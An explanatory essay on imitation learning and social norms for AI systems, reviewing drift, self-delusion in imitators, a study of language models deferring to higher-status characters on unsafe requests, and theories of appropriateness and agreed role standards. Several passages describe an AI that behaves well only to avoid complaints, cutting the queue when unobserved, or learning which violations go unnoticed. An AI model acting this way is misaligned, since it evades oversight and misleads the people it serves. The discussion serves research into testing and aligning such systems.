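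### When a model acts on its own output

When a system acts on its predictions, each prediction depends on its earlier moves. Suppose a robot copies recordings of customers walking to the counter, and each step has a 1% chance of taking it somewhere no customer went. If it always recovers at once, it spends about one step in 100 off the route. If the recordings don't show how to get back and it stays lost, it spends an average of 37 of its first 100 steps off the route. The robot would score 99% in both cases on an open-loop test, which puts it back on a customer's path before every step.

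This build-up of errors is called drift. It can also happen in conversation, where one strange reply draws a puzzled response and the exchange moves further from anything in the training data. The traffic models and GAIL reduce drift by practising on their own output. Another method, Dagger, lets the learner act and then asks an expert what they would have done in the situations the learner reached.

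Drift shrinks as the copy gets better, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that would affect even a perfect predictor. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. The café equivalent is a pair of unmarked doors, one for customers and one for staff only, which regulars can tell apart. A predictor that sees a regular go left can safely infer that the left door is for customers.

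Now let the predictor control a robot. It doesn't know which door is right, so it gives each a probability of 0.5 and happens to go left. If it treats this step as it would treat a regular's, it becomes certain that the left door is for customers, because everyone who went left in the recordings was right to do so. It has taken its own guess as evidence. For a hidden fact $\theta$, an action $a$ and an outcome $o$, the mistaken and correct calculations are

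$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The correct version leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew the fact would take the action. A system can learn about that fact from the results of its actions, but not from having chosen them.

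The mistake can even make an imitator more confident in an action that has just failed. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know which arm is best pulls the third and wins nothing. The probability it gives to the third arm being best should fall from 20% to 8%, but if it counts its own pull as an expert's, that probability rises to 33%. In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, an imitator that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm. In all three runs without the mistake, the imitator was pulling the best arm nearly every time by the end. These runs are too few to measure how often the problem occurs.

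A newcomer risks treating its own actions as evidence of what is allowed. A robot that has entered through the staff door may dismiss the first frown as an anomaly because it is already confident that it chose the customers' door. Ortega and colleagues imagine a similar failure in a fast-food assistant that says there are cheeseburgers on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that there are only tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again.

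The problem largely disappears if the system can observe the hidden fact, for example because the door has a sign. Otherwise, the researchers propose using a teacher who knows the fact. The learner acts, the teacher reveals what they would have done at that point, and training makes the learner more likely to choose the same action. Recordings alone can't replace the teacher. If the robot goes left where the recorded regular went right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and a different recording that starts with a step to the left may come from a café where left was correct. In 2021 the researchers regarded training from recordings alone as an open problem. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much the mistake affects today's language models, most of which are also trained further on their own output.

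The regulars and the negotiators cause the same difficulty, in that both acted on knowledge that the recordings leave out.

### Copying people's faults

A system that overcame all these problems and behaved just as people do might still behave badly. For instance, people often defer to status. In an experiment Stanley Milgram published in 1963, participants gave another person what they believed were severe electric shocks because an authority figure told them to.

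In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) looked for deference in six language models. They had each model play both sides of conversations between people of different rank, using 14 pairs of roles such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. In some conversations, one character tried to change the other's mind. In others, one character made an unsafe request, which the other should have refused. GPT-5 judged the results, and human annotators agreed with its judgements 80–83% of the time.

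| Model | Persuaded by someone of lower status | Persuaded by someone of higher status | Complied with lower status | Complied with higher status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

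Every model yielded more often to the higher-ranking character, both in arguments and when the request was unsafe. The differences are only a few percentage points, but for compliance with unsafe requests they are large relative to the overall rates.

Some of this may not be a fault. A model playing a teacher who defers to a principal may be playing the part accurately, and the principal may know more about the subject. The unsafe requests also vary in seriousness, and one of the paper's examples asks for a dirty joke. The study didn't test people in the same conversations, so it can't show whether the models were more or less deferential than real teachers or chefs.

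The source of the deference is also uncertain. Vijjini and colleagues found little difference between models that were later trained on people's preferences and versions that were not. They conclude that the deference comes mainly from the original training on text, where imitation would produce it. But every version had already had some training in following instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original training.

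Deference didn't always accompany other human traits. People of higher status tend to say "we" more and "I" less, and GPT-4.1's characters did the same. Qwen's characters showed no such pattern, yet Qwen had one of the largest gaps in compliance. A test of style alone would therefore have missed Qwen's deference.

The researchers also instructed the models to show no effect of status. GPT-5's compliance then fell to 0.3% or less whoever asked. But its characters also became very hard to persuade: only 1.8% of higher-status speakers and 1.6% of lower-status ones succeeded. The instruction seems to have made them stubborn towards everyone, which would make them poor colleagues. The smaller models changed much less. Larger models had smaller status gaps in persuasion, but the evidence on compliance is less consistent, since the paper gives the gap for the larger Llama model as 2.1 points in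 one place and 1.1 in another.

A discriminator can't correct such faults, because it rewards a system for resembling people. Suppose that 60% of employees would carry out an improper order from their manager, while a system carries out only 5% of such orders. The best possible discriminator could tell the system from the employees with 77.5% accuracy after a single order. Training the system to fool the discriminator would make it carry out improper orders more often.

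Good behaviour in the recordings can also mislead, since the same actions can serve different goals. A robot that waits in the queue only to avoid complaints looks just like one that waits because people expect it to, until the only customer ahead falls asleep and the first robot walks round him. If such moments make up one scene in 1,000, the two robots will behave the same in 99.9% of scenes in a test drawn from ordinary recordings. To tell them apart, researchers have to create situations where nobody can object.

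### Is imitation a safe default?

Imitation still has considerable advantages. Researchers once worried that a cleaning robot rewarded for a tidy room would throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody had thought to mention phones. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* points out that a language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to somebody. Its developers can simply tell it to act as a human cleaner would. People also know roughly what to expect from a system that imitates humans, and a café already has ways of dealing with ordinary human mistakes. A system that pursues a reward may instead find a strategy that no person would think of, as the networks in NormGym did when they stood still to avoid penalties.

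AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others have argued against relying on mimicry. One objection is that the imitator may lack the abilities of the person it copies. An experienced waiter carries five cups at once because he can keep them steady. A robot with a weaker grip would drop them if it copied him, but would make two trips if it considered what it could manage. The problem with the unmarked doors is similar, except that the imitator lacks the regulars' knowledge rather than their skill.

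Scale is another difficulty. If two in 100 customers jump the queue, a robot that copies them faithfully and joins the queue 500 times a day will jump it ten of those times. A perfect copy also cannot do better than people, whereas Yang and colleagues' network did in the crossing game.

The case for imitation would be stronger if imitators did less harm than reward-trained systems in closed-loop trials with real people, in situations new to both kinds of system. The trials would have to measure how serious each mistake was, because imitation is supposed to avoid rare disasters more than everyday clumsiness. If the imitators' worst mistakes occurred mainly where they lacked a person's skill or knowledge, that would support the objections.

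### Learning what a community finds appropriate

*A theory of appropriateness*, by Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers a standard based on whether a system acts appropriately for its setting, rather than on its likeness to people in general. It starts from the premise that people with different goals live together by relying on a shared sense of what is appropriate, which varies from one setting to another. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for one that handles complaints. On this view, acting well includes following rules that nobody can put into words, such as how close to stand to a stranger.

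The theory also suggests why prediction might do much to help a system act appropriately. It models human decisions as pattern completion, in which the brain continues a sequence of events much as a language model continues a text. If that is right, people themselves act appropriately largely by predicting what comes next, and a system that predicts well already has much of the ability it needs to do the same.

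But the theory explains what a community treats as appropriate, not whether the community is right. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. For example, in a kitchen where everyone obeys the head chef without question, obedience is appropriate under this theory.

The theory would gain support if a single system correctly changed its conduct between settings without reminders and adapted when a community changed what it approved of. NormAct is evidence that current models don't reliably do the first, since they often ignored familiar norms that nobody had mentioned.

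Normative competence is more about how a system learns than what it already knows. Li and colleagues, who built NormGym, credit Hadfield and colleagues (2026) with an account in which a competent agent detects sanctions, works out which behaviour caused them, and adjusts both its own compliance and how it sanctions others.

Li and colleagues give the example of a new employee at a care home, who has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents and when it is acceptable to change the television channel. These rules are unwritten and differ between homes, so a care robot would need to learn them from the reactions of residents and staff, though it would not need to work out what each person ultimately wants.

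An agent with this ability could still learn a bad norm as easily as a good one, and it might also learn which violations people fail to notice. It is also unclear how much a machine should help enforce norms. For example, staff might welcome a robot that moves out of the way when someone frowns, but they might not want it to frown at residents who break a norm.

Better scores in NormGym would matter more if they predicted how well a system does in a real workplace, where penalties are less clear. A trial could place several systems in unfamiliar care homes and test whether those that had learned arbitrary norms fastest drew the fewest complaints. It would also have to check whether the systems behaved the same way when nobody was there to complain.

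### Agreed standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes holding a system to standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on, instead of having it infer and satisfy their preferences. A waiter can do his job without knowing whether a regular who always orders tea actually likes it. He should bring what she ordered, tell her if the kitchen has run out, and warn her about an ingredient she is allergic to. Others can check whether he has done these things, and customers can argue for changing the standards if they are poor.

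Standards can also be higher than people's typical behaviour. A café could require its staff, human or machine, to refuse an unsafe instruction whoever gives it, even if most employees would obey their manager. A system that copied employees or learned from the manager's disapproval would not learn that rule.

Agreeing on the standards is difficult because owners, staff and customers want different things from a waiter, and whoever has the most power may end up writing the list. A written list will also leave gaps, particularly for norms that people follow but can't state. A system would still have to learn those by observation, so written standards may work best as a limit on what it learns from others, not as a replacement for learning.

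To find out, researchers could ask the people affected by a particular job to write standards for it, and record whether they agree. The same people could then judge a system held to those standards against one that infers preferences from behaviour, without knowing which is which. The most informative cases would be those where customers' usual choices are a poor guide to what they want, and those that the standards do not mention.
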